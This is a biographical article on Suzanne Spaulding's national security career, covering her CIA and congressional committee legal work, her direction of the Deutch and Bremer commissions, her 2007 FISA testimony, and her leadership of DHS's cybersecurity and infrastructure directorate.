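# Suzanne Spaulding's career in US national security, from intelligence lawyer to Homeland Security under secretary and CSIS adviser

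## Career in outline and early work as an intelligence lawyer

Suzanne Spaulding is an American lawyer who has worked on national security since the mid-1980s. She advised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), served on the staffs of the two congressional committees that oversee it, and directed two national commissions. From 2011 to 2017 she worked at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where she came to lead the directorate responsible for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. She is now a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. She received her first degree from the University of Virginia in 1978 and her law degree there in 1981, according to the Karsh Institute's *Suzanne Spaulding*, a page on the university's site.

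Her published biographies agree on the posts she held but mostly leave out the years. The Aspen Institute's *Suzanne Spaulding* gives the most dates, so the table relies on it for the 1990s.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| From 1984 | Senior counsel to Senator Arlen Specter |
| 1989–1995 | CIA: assistant general counsel; legal adviser to the Nonproliferation Center |
| 1995–1998 | General counsel, Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |
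| Between 1998 and 2003 | Executive director of two national commissions, on weapons of mass destruction and on terrorism |
| After September 2001 | Consultant at RAND; security counsel to the Business Roundtable |
| 2002 | Appointed to Virginia's Secure Commonwealth Panel |
| September 2003–2004 | Minority staff director, House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |
| Before 2011 (exact years unpublished) | Bingham McCutchen, Bingham Consulting Group, Harbour Group |
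| 2011–2017 | DHS: deputy under secretary, acting under secretary, then under secretary |
| From 2017 | CSIS |
| 2019–2020 | Member, Cyberspace Solarium Commission |

The Aspen page lists Spaulding as under secretary from 2011, which is too early. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations of Hon. Stevan E. Bunnell and Suzanne E. Spaulding* (2014), the record of her confirmation hearing, shows that she was still acting under secretary in September 2013. The Solarium dates come from the Karsh Institute. CSIS's *Suzanne Spaulding* describes her Solarium membership in the present tense, while Lawfare's *Suzanne Spaulding* uses the past tense.

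### The intelligence committees and their lawyers

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (the intelligence committees) oversee the US spy agencies. They monitor the agencies on behalf of courts, reporters and voters, who can see little of what the agencies do. They draft the bills that authorise intelligence activities and spending, and they question officials, usually in private. When the Senate committee considered surveillance law in May 2007, its chairman, John D. Rockefeller, remarked on how unusual it was to do so in open session (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2007). The Senate committee also examines the president's nominees for senior intelligence posts.

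Members of both parties sit on each committee, and each party has its own staff. The party that controls the chamber supplies the chair and holds most of the seats. The Congressional Directory's *Select and Special Committees of the House* (2001) lists eleven seats on the House committee for the Republican majority, one of them vacant, and nine for the Democrats. The staff director works for the chair, who sets the agenda. The minority staff director works for the ranking member, the senior member of the other party. The minority staff reads the same budgets and questions the same officials, but it has to persuade the chair before the committee takes anything up. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats said on their website that they worked closely with the majority while offering a separate minority perspective.

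Spaulding was an assistant general counsel at the CIA before she became general counsel to a congressional committee. A CIA assistant general counsel is a lawyer in the agency's legal office, with the agency as a client. These lawyers tell officers planning an operation whether statutes, presidential orders and internal rules permit it. A committee's general counsel is its chief lawyer, who works on the text of bills, tells members what existing law lets the agencies do, and advises on the committee's own powers, for instance when an agency withholds documents. Both jobs draw on much the same body of law, but the CIA lawyer applies it before the agency acts, while the committee's lawyer often applies it afterwards.

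### From Specter's office to the House committee

Specter, a Republican from Pennsylvania, gave Spaulding her start in the field. She writes in *Responding to The Inspector General's Findings of Improper Use* (Spaulding, 2007) that she started in 1984 as senior counsel. She began to study terrorism in Specter's office, according to *Suzanne Spaulding* (2004), a Government Executive profile written while she was at the House committee.

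Spaulding then worked at the CIA from 1989 to 1995. The Aspen Institute lists one post for the whole period, legal adviser to the Nonproliferation Center, which worked for the director of central intelligence on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. CSIS lists two posts, assistant general counsel and legal adviser to the center. She was most likely an assistant general counsel throughout and advised the center for some of that time.

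By June 1995 Spaulding was working for Specter again, who now chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. *Hearing on the Nomination of George J. Tenet* (1995), the committee's record of its hearing on his nomination as deputy director of central intelligence, lists her as "chief counsel". Later biographies give her title as "general counsel", and Spaulding told the committee in 2007 that she had been its general counsel and deputy staff director. "Chief counsel" and "general counsel" appear to be names for the same post, with the deputy's duties added at some point. She stayed until 1998.

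In September 2003 she returned to committee work, this time for the Democrats, as minority staff director of the House intelligence committee. Government Executive reported that she managed seven people who monitored the intelligence agencies' budgets and activities. She worked for Jane Harman, a California Democrat who had become ranking member that year when Nancy Pelosi left to lead the House Democrats, according to Government Executive's *Rep. Jane Harman* (2004). The two already knew each other from the terrorism commission, on which Harman had sat.

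At Spaulding's 2013 confirmation hearing, Senator Tom Carper, the chair, called her a former "Staff Director" of the House committee, either by mistake or as shorthand. Both the 2004 profile and the CSIS biography say she was minority staff director. Republicans controlled the House in 2003 and 2004, so the staff director answered to the Republican chairman, while Spaulding ran a small team that had access but no control of the agenda.

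Spaulding also said in the profile that the committee's members and staff had learned to ask more rigorously what analysts based their judgments on and how reliable the sources were. She wanted the agencies to pool their expertise instead of keeping it within their own jurisdictions.

### Private practice and advisory work

Between and after these government jobs, Spaulding worked for companies, a state government and the legal profession. The attacks of 11 September 2001 shaped much of this work. Soon after the attacks, she became a homeland-security consultant at RAND, a research organisation. She also served as security counsel to the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, and worked with the electricity, nuclear power and chemical industries as they reviewed their security.

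Those industries are part of what the government calls critical infrastructure, systems such as power, water and communications whose failure would seriously harm the country. By 2013 DHS divided it into 16 sectors. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so to protect it, the government has to regulate or persuade the owners. Spaulding encountered this problem from the owners' perspective about a decade before she worked on it at DHS.

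In 2002 Mark Warner, then governor of Virginia, appointed her to the Secure Commonwealth Panel, which advised the governor and the state legislature on preparedness. When Warner endorsed her to the senators in 2013, he said that the issues the panel dealt with were very similar to those she would handle at DHS, and that he had been her friend for more than 30 years.

CSIS also lists commercial posts for Spaulding, as managing partner of the Harbour Group, principal in the Bingham Consulting Group, and "of counsel" to the law firm Bingham McCutchen, a title for a lawyer attached to a firm who is neither a partner nor an associate. It does not give dates or clients for any of these posts.

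By early 2004, Spaulding had chaired the American Bar Association (ABA) Standing Committee on Law and National Security. American University Washington College of Law's *Suzanne Spaulding* also credits her with founding the ABA's Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, but gives no date. The same biography lists her as a member of a CSIS commission that drew up a bipartisan cybersecurity strategy ahead of the 2008 election, so her move towards computer security began before she joined DHS.

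### The 2007 testimony on surveillance law

Most of the advice Spaulding gave as a government lawyer stayed inside the government. Her views on intelligence law are easier to find in her 2007 testimony to Congress, where she appeared several times as an outside expert.

The main subject was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law that governs wiretapping and similar spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The government ordinarily applies to a judge of a special court, who must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A terrorist group can count as a foreign power. "Minimisation" rules limit what the agencies may keep and share about Americans whose conversations they pick up incidentally.

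After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began to monitor some calls and emails between Americans and people abroad without going to that court. The administration of George W. Bush called this the Terrorist Surveillance Program and gave two legal grounds for it. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales argued that Congress had in effect amended FISA when it authorised the use of force after the attacks. The administration also relied on the president's inherent powers under the Constitution. Specter, by then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, rejected both arguments in February 2006, in remarks to Gonzales reprinted by the Center on Law and Security (2007). He said that members of Congress had reacted to the first with "general shock", and that a president who acted on the second would be disregarding powers that belonged to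 Congress.

The practical case for changing FISA was stronger. Communications had changed since 1978, and a message between two foreigners overseas might now pass through equipment in the United States and so fall under a law about spying at home. Spaulding (2007) agreed in *Testimony of Suzanne E. Spaulding*, a statement for the Senate intelligence committee in May, that such messages "should not suddenly fall within FISA's scope" because of their route. But she objected that the administration's bill went much further. It would, for example, have treated any foreigner who merely possessed "foreign intelligence information" as an agent of a foreign power, even one who worked for an American newspaper and had no link to terrorism.

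In August 2007, just before its recess, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which loosened FISA. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the act on 25 September. McConnell (2007), the director of national intelligence (DNI), presented the government's case in *Statement for the Record*. Spaulding (2007) argued in *Strengthening FISA* that the act provided neither clear rules nor careful oversight.

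Her argument starts from the definition of "electronic surveillance", the term that determines where FISA's protections apply. Section 105A of the new act excluded from that definition any surveillance directed at a person reasonably believed to be abroad. An American at the other end of the call therefore lost all of the statute's protection, with no minimisation requirement, court review or reports to Congress. Internal rules might still protect that person, but the executive branch could change them at any time.

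Spaulding pointed out that Section 105B, which contained safeguards, was optional. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence "may" use it when they need to compel a company to help, but a company that expects the government to shield it from lawsuits may help without being compelled.

The section also opened with the words "notwithstanding any other law". Spaulding argued that, read literally, it let the government collect communications inside the United States that concerned someone abroad, whatever other statutes said. That would cover a letter between two people in the country that mentioned a third person overseas. It might even cover a search of a family's home for a letter from a son abroad, though she granted that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, would be an obstacle. The administration replied that it had not intended anything so broad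 and would help to clarify the wording. That answer did not refute her reading of the text, but it makes the home search example evidence of poor drafting rather than of a plan to search homes.

Minimisation was a subtler point and, I think it fair to say on the statute's own logic, a better one.

FISA has a looser set of rules for surveillance that a judge has already approved and a stricter set for when the attorney general acts alone. Under the stricter rules, the government needs a court order to use or share the contents of an American's communication, or to keep them beyond 72 hours, unless the contents indicate a threat of death or serious injury. The looser rules appeared to apply under the new act, even though no judge approved the individual target.

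Spaulding asked Congress for these changes:

- The stricter minimisation rules should cover everything the government collects under section 105B.
- The government should keep checking, for as long as the surveillance lasts, whether the target is really abroad and whether the other party is in the United States. Phone companies manage this, she observed, when they charge her more for calls made overseas.
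- The inspectors general of the Justice Department and of the DNI should report jointly every 90 days.
- Any new power should reach terrorism targets only, because the administration had presented it to the public as a defence against terrorism.
- Congress should not grant immunity to companies that had helped with the NSA programme before it knew what they had done. A letter from the attorney general certifying that a request was legal already protected them.

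The demand for inspectors' reports arose because the FBI had recently misused national security letters, which order companies to hand over records without a judge's approval, and the attorney general had reportedly failed to inform Congress properly about the problems. In her April testimony, Spaulding had cited nine letters that the FBI used in a single investigation to obtain information on more than 11,000 phone numbers.

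In *Warrantless Surveillance and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a version of her testimony for a House hearing on 5 September, Spaulding (2007) preferred the approach of a bill by Silvestre Reyes, the House intelligence committee's chairman, to simply returning to the old law. The bill would have openly authorised surveillance of targets abroad, with safeguards against "reverse targeting", in which the government names a foreigner as the target in order to listen to an American. Before any larger overhaul, she wanted a joint congressional inquiry into all intelligence collection inside the country, by the military and the CIA as well as the FBI.

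Spaulding also argued that weak legal foundations had damaged security. Doubts about the NSA programme's legality had reportedly shut it down for weeks and might have driven officials to leak it. Press reports suggested that only about ten intercepts a year, out of thousands, had looked suspicious enough to justify monitoring all the domestic communications of the person at the American end. This argument is weaker than her reading of the statute because it relies on press accounts of a secret programme and guesses about why people leaked. The low yield also proves little if one of those ten intercepts stopped an attack.

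All of this depended on whether FISA could constitutionally bind the president, which was in dispute. At the 5 September hearing Turner (2007), a law professor at the University of Virginia, directed the accusation of lawbreaking at Congress instead of the president in *Is Congress the Real "Lawbreaker"*. If the president may conduct this surveillance whatever FISA provides, none of the safeguards Spaulding listed is binding. She recognised this problem and asked Congress to get a firmer commitment from the administration to obey the law before Congress did more work on drafting one.

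## Directing two national commissions on weapons proliferation and terrorism

After leaving the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1998, Spaulding ran the staff of two temporary commissions, one on the spread of weapons of mass destruction and one on terrorism. Congress creates such a commission through a law that sets its question and deadline, names the officials who will choose its members, and closes it soon after it reports. Commissioners can hold hearings and ask agencies for information, but they depend on the president, the agencies and Congress to make changes.

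Under the law establishing the National Commission on Terrorism, reprinted in its report *Countering the Changing Threat of International Terrorism* (2000), party leaders in the House and Senate chose ten commissioners, and the Speaker of the House picked one of them as chair. The chair could hire and dismiss an executive director and up to three other staff, and agencies could lend more. An executive director typically organises the research, lines up the witnesses and oversees the drafting. The commissioners decide the report's findings and recommendations and answer for them. The ten commissioners, but none of the staff, signed the letter sending the report to Congress (National Commission on Terrorism, 2000).

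### The Deutch commission on weapons proliferation

Congress set up the first commission to judge how well the federal government was organised to combat the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is usually known by the name of its chairman, John Deutch, a former director of central intelligence. Specter, for whom Spaulding had worked twice, sponsored the legislation and became vice chairman.

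Spaulding (1999) described the Deutch Commission's poor start in *The Deutch Commission Report*, published in the journal *Nonproliferation Review*. The October 1996 law gave the commission 18 months for its work, but President Bill Clinton and congressional leaders did not finish appointing the eight commissioners until December 1997. The Senate voted for more time, but the House did not vote before the deadline, and the commission shut down in June 1998. Congress revived it that autumn with twelve members and a new deadline of July 1999.

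Congress also barred the Deutch Commission from examining how well the country could respond to an attack at home and whether its sanctions laws worked. In *Combating Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), the commissioners objected to the first restriction, arguing that a good response at home also helps to deter an attack and that the government should plan for both together.

The commission sent a questionnaire to every federal agency that worked on proliferation and held about 125 meetings with senior officials and outside specialists. Its staff interviewed lower-level officials and found that nobody was in charge from day to day. Agencies with overlapping duties set their own priorities, and no one could calculate how much the government spent on the problem. Specter put the number of agencies involved at 96, according to the Independent Institute, a think tank. At least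 ten House committees shared oversight.

Spaulding gave examples of this in practice. In 1998 the government moved five kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Georgia, the former Soviet republic, to Britain, but the planning took a long time and officials had trouble finding the resources. Several departments were paying for sensors to detect biological weapons, but in most cases no user was willing to put them into service.

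The main recommendations were:

- The president should consider giving the vice president a special role in the National Security Council, to keep attention and money on the problem.
- A new national director for combating proliferation should lead a council of senior officials from the agencies.
- The federal budget should have a separate heading for this spending, with a yearly review.
- The national director should oversee one government-wide plan for acquiring technology.
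- Exporters should file their shipping declarations electronically, so that officials could spot worrying buyers more easily.
- The appropriations committees in each chamber should assign someone to follow proliferation spending across their subcommittees.

The idea of a single coordinator had support outside the commission. In *Commission to Assess the Organization of the Federal Government*, testimony for the Carnegie Endowment, Cirincione (1999) asked for one with "commensurate budget authority". The commission proposed a weaker position, a national director who would be a deputy assistant to the president, report through the national security adviser and work on budgets with the White House budget office. An official of that rank would probably struggle to overrule a cabinet secretary about money. The commissioners did not entirely agree either, since six of the twelve attached additional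 views to the report.

Clinton welcomed the report on 14 July 1999, the day it came out, and gave a group of agencies 60 days to advise on specific steps (Clinton (1999), *Statement on the Deutch-Specter Commission Report*). Specter introduced two bills, and the one on electronic export declarations had reached House-Senate negotiations by late September, when Spaulding was writing. She had no decision to report on the proposed national director, on which most of the other proposals depended.

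### The Bremer commission on terrorism

Congress created the National Commission on Terrorism in October 1998, two months after bombs destroyed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Its chairman was L. Paul Bremer, the State Department's ambassador-at-large for counterterrorism in the late 1980s. The commission had six months to review policy on international terrorism and published its report on 5 June 2000.

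The National Commission on Terrorism faced a dispute over its membership before it met. In 1999 Salam Al-Marayati of the Muslim Public Affairs Council, a congressional leader's nominee, lost his place after Jewish groups accused him of condoning terrorism, according to JTA's *Terror report reopens rift between U.S. Jews, Arabs* (2000). Al-Marayati said in Beliefnet's *A Response to the National Commission on Terrorism* (2000) that he lost it because he had refused to apply the word "terrorism" only to Arabs and Muslims. Juliette Kayyem, a Lebanese American civil rights lawyer, took the seat. Muslim organisations told the Los Angeles Times that her appointment did not settle their concerns (*Arab American Named to U.S. Terrorism Panel*, 1999).

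The commissioners thought American policy was broadly right but poorly executed. They argued that terrorists increasingly wanted to kill as many people as possible, and that loose networks such as al-Qaeda relied less on governments for support. They therefore wanted the government to name Afghanistan a state sponsor of terrorism, to consider listing Greece and Pakistan as "not cooperating fully", and to pursue private fundraising with tax and money-laundering law as well as terrorism law. They also wanted the FBI to employ "reports officers" to pick useful intelligence out of its case files and pass it to other agencies.

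The commission returned to the Deutch commission's problem of divided responsibility, but counterterrorism already had a national coordinator at the White House. Forty-five departments and agencies ran counterterrorism programmes, and the coordinator had no part in the budget office's decisions about what to fund. The commission asked for the coordinator and the head of the budget office to agree on the budget guidance. This is fair evidence that the national director proposed in 1999 would have needed more power over money than the Deutch commission offered.

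The commission criticised the Justice Department for demanding more evidence for wiretaps than FISA required, but did not ask Congress to loosen the law. FISA allowed a wiretap on a foreign visitor if there was probable cause to believe that the person belonged to an international terrorist group, but the department's lawyers also wanted evidence of wrongdoing or of the group's intentions. Kayyem did not concur with that part of the report.

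### Informants, students and soldiers

Three proposals drew most of the criticism.

The first concerned CIA informants. In 1995, after allegations that the agency had recruited people guilty of serious human rights abuses, it introduced a series of headquarters reviews for informants with such a record. The commission wanted to exempt terrorist informants from these reviews and return to the older checks on reliability, access and value. Bremer told senators that an attack might happen before an officer got through the reviews, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the National Commission on Terrorism* (2001), the record of a hearing on 8 June 2000.

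The CIA responded that headquarters had never refused a request to recruit a valuable terrorist source. Richard Shelby, the committee's chairman, suspected that this missed the problem, because the rules might discourage officers from taking the risk in the first place. Richard Bryan, the vice chairman, wanted senior officials to keep reviewing these cases and said that, as far as he knew, the policy had worked well. The refusal figures don't show whether the rules discouraged officers, because they leave out requests that officers decided not to make.

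The commission's proposal on foreign students started from the case of one of the 1993 World Trade Center bombers, who had entered on a student visa, dropped out and stayed illegally. The immigration service was testing a computerised tracking system at 20 southern universities, and the commission saw it as a model for the whole country. The commissioners gave a student's switch from English literature to nuclear physics as an example of what the system would record.

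Hussein Ibish of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee criticised that example in Democracy Now!'s *Anti-Terrorism Report Recommends Surveillance of International Students* (2000), arguing that the government should investigate crimes and leave lawful study alone. NAFSA, an association of international educators, saw no evidence that foreign students were a terrorist threat and feared a kind of racial profiling, according to The Village Voice's *College Confidential*. Bremer replied that universities had been required since 1965 to report on all foreign students, including their fields of study, and that Congress had ordered the computerised version in 1996.

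His legal argument was stronger. But Tully (2000) noted in *U.S. Terror Report Raises Civil Liberties Concerns* that he also told reporters universities were often lax about reporting. A working national database would therefore have changed a good deal for students, even if the law behind it was old.

The commission asked for contingency plans under which the president could put the Defense Department in charge of the federal response to a catastrophic attack. Under existing plans, the FBI and the Federal Emergency Management Agency had the lead. Ibish called the proposal a threat to the separation between the military and domestic policing, and complained that the report did not define a catastrophe. When Bremer denied that the military could take over before an attack, Ibish read out the recommendation, which included the words "prior to an imminent attack", and Bremer conceded the point.

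His main defence was that after tens of thousands of deaths, the pressure on a president to act would be overwhelming, and officials who had not planned would be more likely to trample on people's rights. He cited the imprisonment of Japanese Americans after Pearl Harbor. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering the Changing Threat of International Terrorism* (2001) records that he told the committee on 15 June that the Pentagon's civilian leaders would be in charge. His argument is a reasonable case for having a plan, but it does not answer Ibish's question about what limits the plan should contain.

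Other critics objected to the report as a whole. James Zogby of the Arab American Institute called it a throwback to the McCarthy era, and Hala Maksoud, president of Ibish's organisation, expected donors to grow afraid of supporting legitimate charities, according to *Arab Americans Vow to Fight New 'Anti Terrorism' Plan* (Nasser, 2000). Kayyem accepted that the proposals would affect Arabs and Muslims differently from other Americans, but said that the commission had not singled out any group. The commission partly addressed one of these groups' longest-standing complaints, the immigration service's use of secret evidence to deport suspects. The commissioners wanted the accused to have an unclassified summary and a lawyer with clearance to see the rest, but Arab American groups wanted an end to secret evidence altogether.

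### Before and after September 2001

Little happened at first. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had no plans for sanctions on Greece or Pakistan. In July 2000 Senators Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein attached many of the proposals to an intelligence bill, but Patrick Leahy, citing civil liberties, threatened to hold up the whole bill. Kyl and Feinstein moved the proposals to a separate bill, which passed the Senate in November in a weaker form and died in the House. The New Republic's *Sin Of Commission*, an October 2001 article, recounts these events.

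Accounts conflict on whether the weakened bill addressed the CIA's informant rules. The New Republic said it did nothing to loosen them, while the Congressional Research Service's *National Commission on Terrorism Report* (2001) lists easier recruitment of informants among the bill's measures. The bill never became law, so the rules stayed as they were.

By the magazine's own account, Leahy stopped the legislation on civil-liberties grounds. The article still blames the agencies most, for protecting their turf, and the CIA and FBI did resist the legislation.

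After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government took up several of the ideas within weeks.

| Proposal | Before the attacks | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Looser CIA informant rules | CIA opposed the change | Bush administration sought a return to the pre-1995 rules |
| Nationwide tracking of foreign students | Trial at 20 universities | Congress set a deadline of January 2003 |
| Pressure on Pakistan and Afghanistan | No plans for sanctions on Pakistan | Administration pressed Pakistan and moved against Afghanistan |
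| Action on terrorist funds | In the Senate bill that died | Treasury planned to cut off Osama bin Laden's money |
| Wider sharing of FBI intelligence | In the Senate bill that died | Administration promised that agencies would share |

The entries on the Bush administration describe its plans in early October 2001, as The New Republic reported them. The magazine's list did not include having the Pentagon lead after a catastrophe. Student tracking advanced the furthest on paper, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General thought the immigration service was unlikely to meet the deadline.

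The commission deserves only some of the credit for these changes. The attacks changed what Congress and the president were willing to do, and the student system originated in the 1996 law. But the commission had worked out and debated many of the measures more than a year before anyone in power treated them as urgent.

### Spaulding's own part

Both reports list Spaulding as executive director and attribute their findings to the commissioners. At the terrorism commission, she headed a staff of eleven, including herself, with six advisers. Bremer and his fellow commissioners defended the report in public. Her 1999 article on the Deutch report comes closest to a statement of her own, but it is almost entirely about what "the Commission" had found.

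Spaulding's experience was relevant to the Deutch commission, which examined the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, where she had been a lawyer. The commission wanted the center to plan better ways of detecting weapons, but the proposal was not necessarily hers. A former CIA official told The New Republic that the agency's timidity about informants dated from Deutch's time as director. Spaulding ran the staff for Deutch and then for a commission that wanted to undo the informant rules from his era, so neither report is a safe guide to her own views.

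Spaulding may also have worked for a third panel. Senator Warner told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2013 that she had "worked for" Jim Gilmore, his predecessor as governor of Virginia, "on his Committee on Terrorism". Gilmore chaired a federal advisory panel on the domestic response to terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, the subject that Congress had barred the Deutch commission from examining. Warner gave her no title, and her CSIS biography does not mention the panel. His wording suggests a staff or advisory role but does not establish that she was a member, and he may have confused Gilmore's panel with Bremer's.

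## Running cybersecurity and infrastructure protection at Homeland Security, 2011–2017

Spaulding joined DHS in 2011 as deputy under secretary of the National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD), which handled cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The commissions she had worked on could only recommend changes, but at DHS she ran programmes whose results Congress and its auditors could count. She became NPPD's acting head in 2013, after Under Secretary Rand Beers moved up to help run the department.

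The Senate Homeland Security committee questioned Spaulding on 18 September 2013 and later sent her nomination to the floor by voice vote (Defense Daily, *Committee Sends DHS Nominees To Senate For Confirmation*). The full Senate confirmed her on 6 March 2014, also by voice vote (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Chairman Carper, Ranking Member Coburn Commend Senate on Confirmation*, 2014). She left in January 2017, when the Obama administration ended.

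Spaulding therefore held the confirmed post for less than three of her five years at DHS. The Aspen Institute's biography dates the post from 2011 because it applies her final title to her whole time at the department.

The hearing was friendly, but Tom Coburn of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, said that NPPD had a "troubled track record". He also thought the country could not afford a homeland security department that prepared for every kind of hazard, and wanted it to return to counterterrorism. Spaulding replied that storms and floods show how a failure in one system spreads to others, which helps in planning for sabotage or a cyberattack. This is a good reason to study natural disasters, but it does not answer Coburn's complaint that DHS had given states $35 billion for purposes other than counterterrorism without measuring whether anyone was safer.

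### What the directorate contained

NPPD had five parts, which the Women's Media Center lists in its profile of Spaulding.

| Part | Main work |
|---|---|
| Office of Cybersecurity and Communications | Defending civilian agencies' networks; helping companies with cyber incidents |
| Office of Infrastructure Protection | Working with the owners of critical infrastructure; regulating chemical plants |
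| Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis | Studying how a failure in one system affects others |
| Office of Biometric Identity Management | Matching fingerprints and similar records for identity checks |
| Federal Protective Service | Guarding federal buildings |

Spaulding managed a budget of $3 billion and a workforce of 18,000, according to CSIS (2017). Both figures overstate the size of the cybersecurity operation. In budget testimony, Spaulding and her deputy for cybersecurity, Phyllis Schneck, asked for $2.9 billion for the following year, of which $1.3 billion would come from Federal Protective Service fees (Spaulding and Schneck, 2014). The 18,000 almost certainly included the protective service's roughly 13,000 contract guards, since her directorate, NPPD, had only a few thousand federal employees.

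As a manager, Spaulding mainly wanted to get these parts to work together. She told the senators that the parts occupied about ten buildings in the Washington area alone. She moved the watch centre for physical infrastructure in with the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, which ran around the clock and where company representatives with security clearances sat beside officials. In the 2013 fiscal year the cyber centre received 228,244 incident reports, 41 percent more than in 2012, and sent 23 teams to help on site.

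Spaulding and Schneck cited the April 2013 attack on an electricity substation at Metcalf, California, to support the case for integration. Someone cut fibre-optic cables and fired at the equipment. The attack involved no hacking, but the damage degraded telephone service across Santa Clara County and cut the substation's link to a remote facility. Separate cybersecurity and physical security offices would each have seen only part of the problem.

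### The chemical plant backlog

Coburn worried most about the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme DHS had started in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the programme worked. DHS identified high-risk plants mainly by the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. Each of these plants had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. DHS authorised plans that looked adequate on paper, then inspected the sites before giving final approval.

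Coburn told the hearing that DHS had approved 25 plans out of some 5,000, and later corrected the figure to 6 percent. He added that the department had not made a single onsite visit. Spaulding answered with her own figures:

- DHS had authorised more than 700 plans.
- It had inspected more than 400 plants.
- It had approved nearly 300 plans.

Coburn's 6 percent of 5,000 is 300, so he and Spaulding agreed on how many plans DHS had approved. He considered that a failure, while Spaulding thought it showed that a programme with serious management problems had "turned a corner". They disagreed about inspections, and Coburn was probably wrong. DHS inspected a plant before approving its plan, so his 6 percent implies a few hundred visits.

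Coburn had a stronger case when he objected that nobody had checked the approved plants against the government's security lists. CFATS required plants to screen their workers for terrorist ties, but only the government holds the terrorist watchlist, and the programme that let plants use it did not start until 2015.

In 2013 GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review a backlog of about 3,120 plans, but DHS had approved most of them by the time Spaulding left. At the hearing she credited the early progress to new leaders who had arrived shortly before she did, and she praised David Wulf, who was running the programme by then. In December 2014 Congress passed a law that authorised CFATS for four years. Until then the programme had depended on extensions in spending bills.

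The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Since then CISA, the agency that replaced NPPD, has been unable to enforce the rules or inspect plants under them, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*. The House had voted 409–1 to renew CFATS, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). The administration's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting $40.0 million and 178 posts, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog.

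In 2023, the government classed about 3,200 plants as high-risk and was continuously checking some 500,000 people against the watchlist for them. The checks, which cost about $500,000 a year, stopped when the law lapsed. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer them voluntarily. CISA rejected the recommendation, although its officials told GAO that the gap posed significant risks. They also said the agency had not assessed how the end of CFATS had affected security.

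### How EINSTEIN worked, and what it missed

EINSTEIN is the set of sensors DHS uses to protect the networks of civilian federal agencies. DHS built it in three stages, each adding a function at the points where an agency's network connects to the internet.

1. The first version records which addresses communicate, when, and how much data they exchange.
2. The second compares the traffic with "signatures", patterns that analysts have taken from known attacks, and alerts DHS when it finds a match. It cannot stop the traffic.
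3. The third, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, can block an attack. Internet providers run it, using threat information from the government. If an agency's computer tries to reach a web address known to be malicious, the provider redirects the request to a safe one. The provider also filters out emails that carry known malicious links or attachments.

The third version began protecting its first agency in July 2013. By February 2014, seven departments and agencies had at least one of its two protections, and DHS planned to complete the system in fiscal 2016. Spaulding and Schneck asked for $378 million for the wider programme in the 2015 budget and described the change as a shift from a passive to an active role in defence.

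An attacker who uses new tools and new addresses can get past all three versions. The first leaves analysts to notice anything odd in the records, and the other two look for things that somebody has already identified as malicious.

This happened at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the government's personnel files. In 2015 the office disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people and background-investigation records on 21.5 million, with some overlap. OPM had found the intrusion that April with new tools on its own network, not through EINSTEIN. DHS then made signatures from the evidence and used EINSTEIN to search for the same activity elsewhere, which led investigators to the theft of personnel files from a data centre at the Interior Department.

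GAO reviewed EINSTEIN in January 2016 and concluded that it only partly met its objectives. The system had signatures relating to only 29, or about 6 percent, of the 489 known vulnerabilities that auditors checked in common programs such as web browsers and document readers. It did not look for unusual behaviour that might reveal an unknown attack, and it did not block malicious content in ordinary web traffic. All 23 large civilian agencies in the review sent at least some traffic through the detection sensors, but only five received the blocking service.

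DHS accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. Its officials also argued that they had always intended EINSTEIN to be a basic, signature-based layer of protection for the whole government, and that each agency remained responsible for defending its own systems.

I think this answer is fair about the design but weak on the 6 percent figure, because the missing signatures were for vulnerabilities that were already public.

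The second layer was the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which places sensors inside an agency's network to detect unauthorised devices, faulty settings and unpatched software. Spaulding told the senators that under the old rules, agencies assessed their systems every three years and produced a thick binder. She wanted results every one to three days. By April 2014 DHS had agreements with 108 departments and agencies, but DHS had just placed its first order for the sensors, so the programme did little to help OPM.

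### Sharing threat indicators

A company that has been attacked often has information that could protect others, known as threat indicators, such as the address of the attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. In 2013 company lawyers hesitated to release these indicators, partly because customers might sue over privacy and partly because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law.

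Spaulding told the senators that the best protection against lawsuits was a statute setting out exactly what companies could share, with privacy rules built in. She said some protection from liability might also be necessary, but it should be "very targeted", since the law generally creates liability for good reasons. Her position had changed little since 2007, when she opposed immunity for telephone companies that had helped the NSA before Congress knew what they had done. In 2013 she was willing to protect companies for conduct that Congress had defined in advance.

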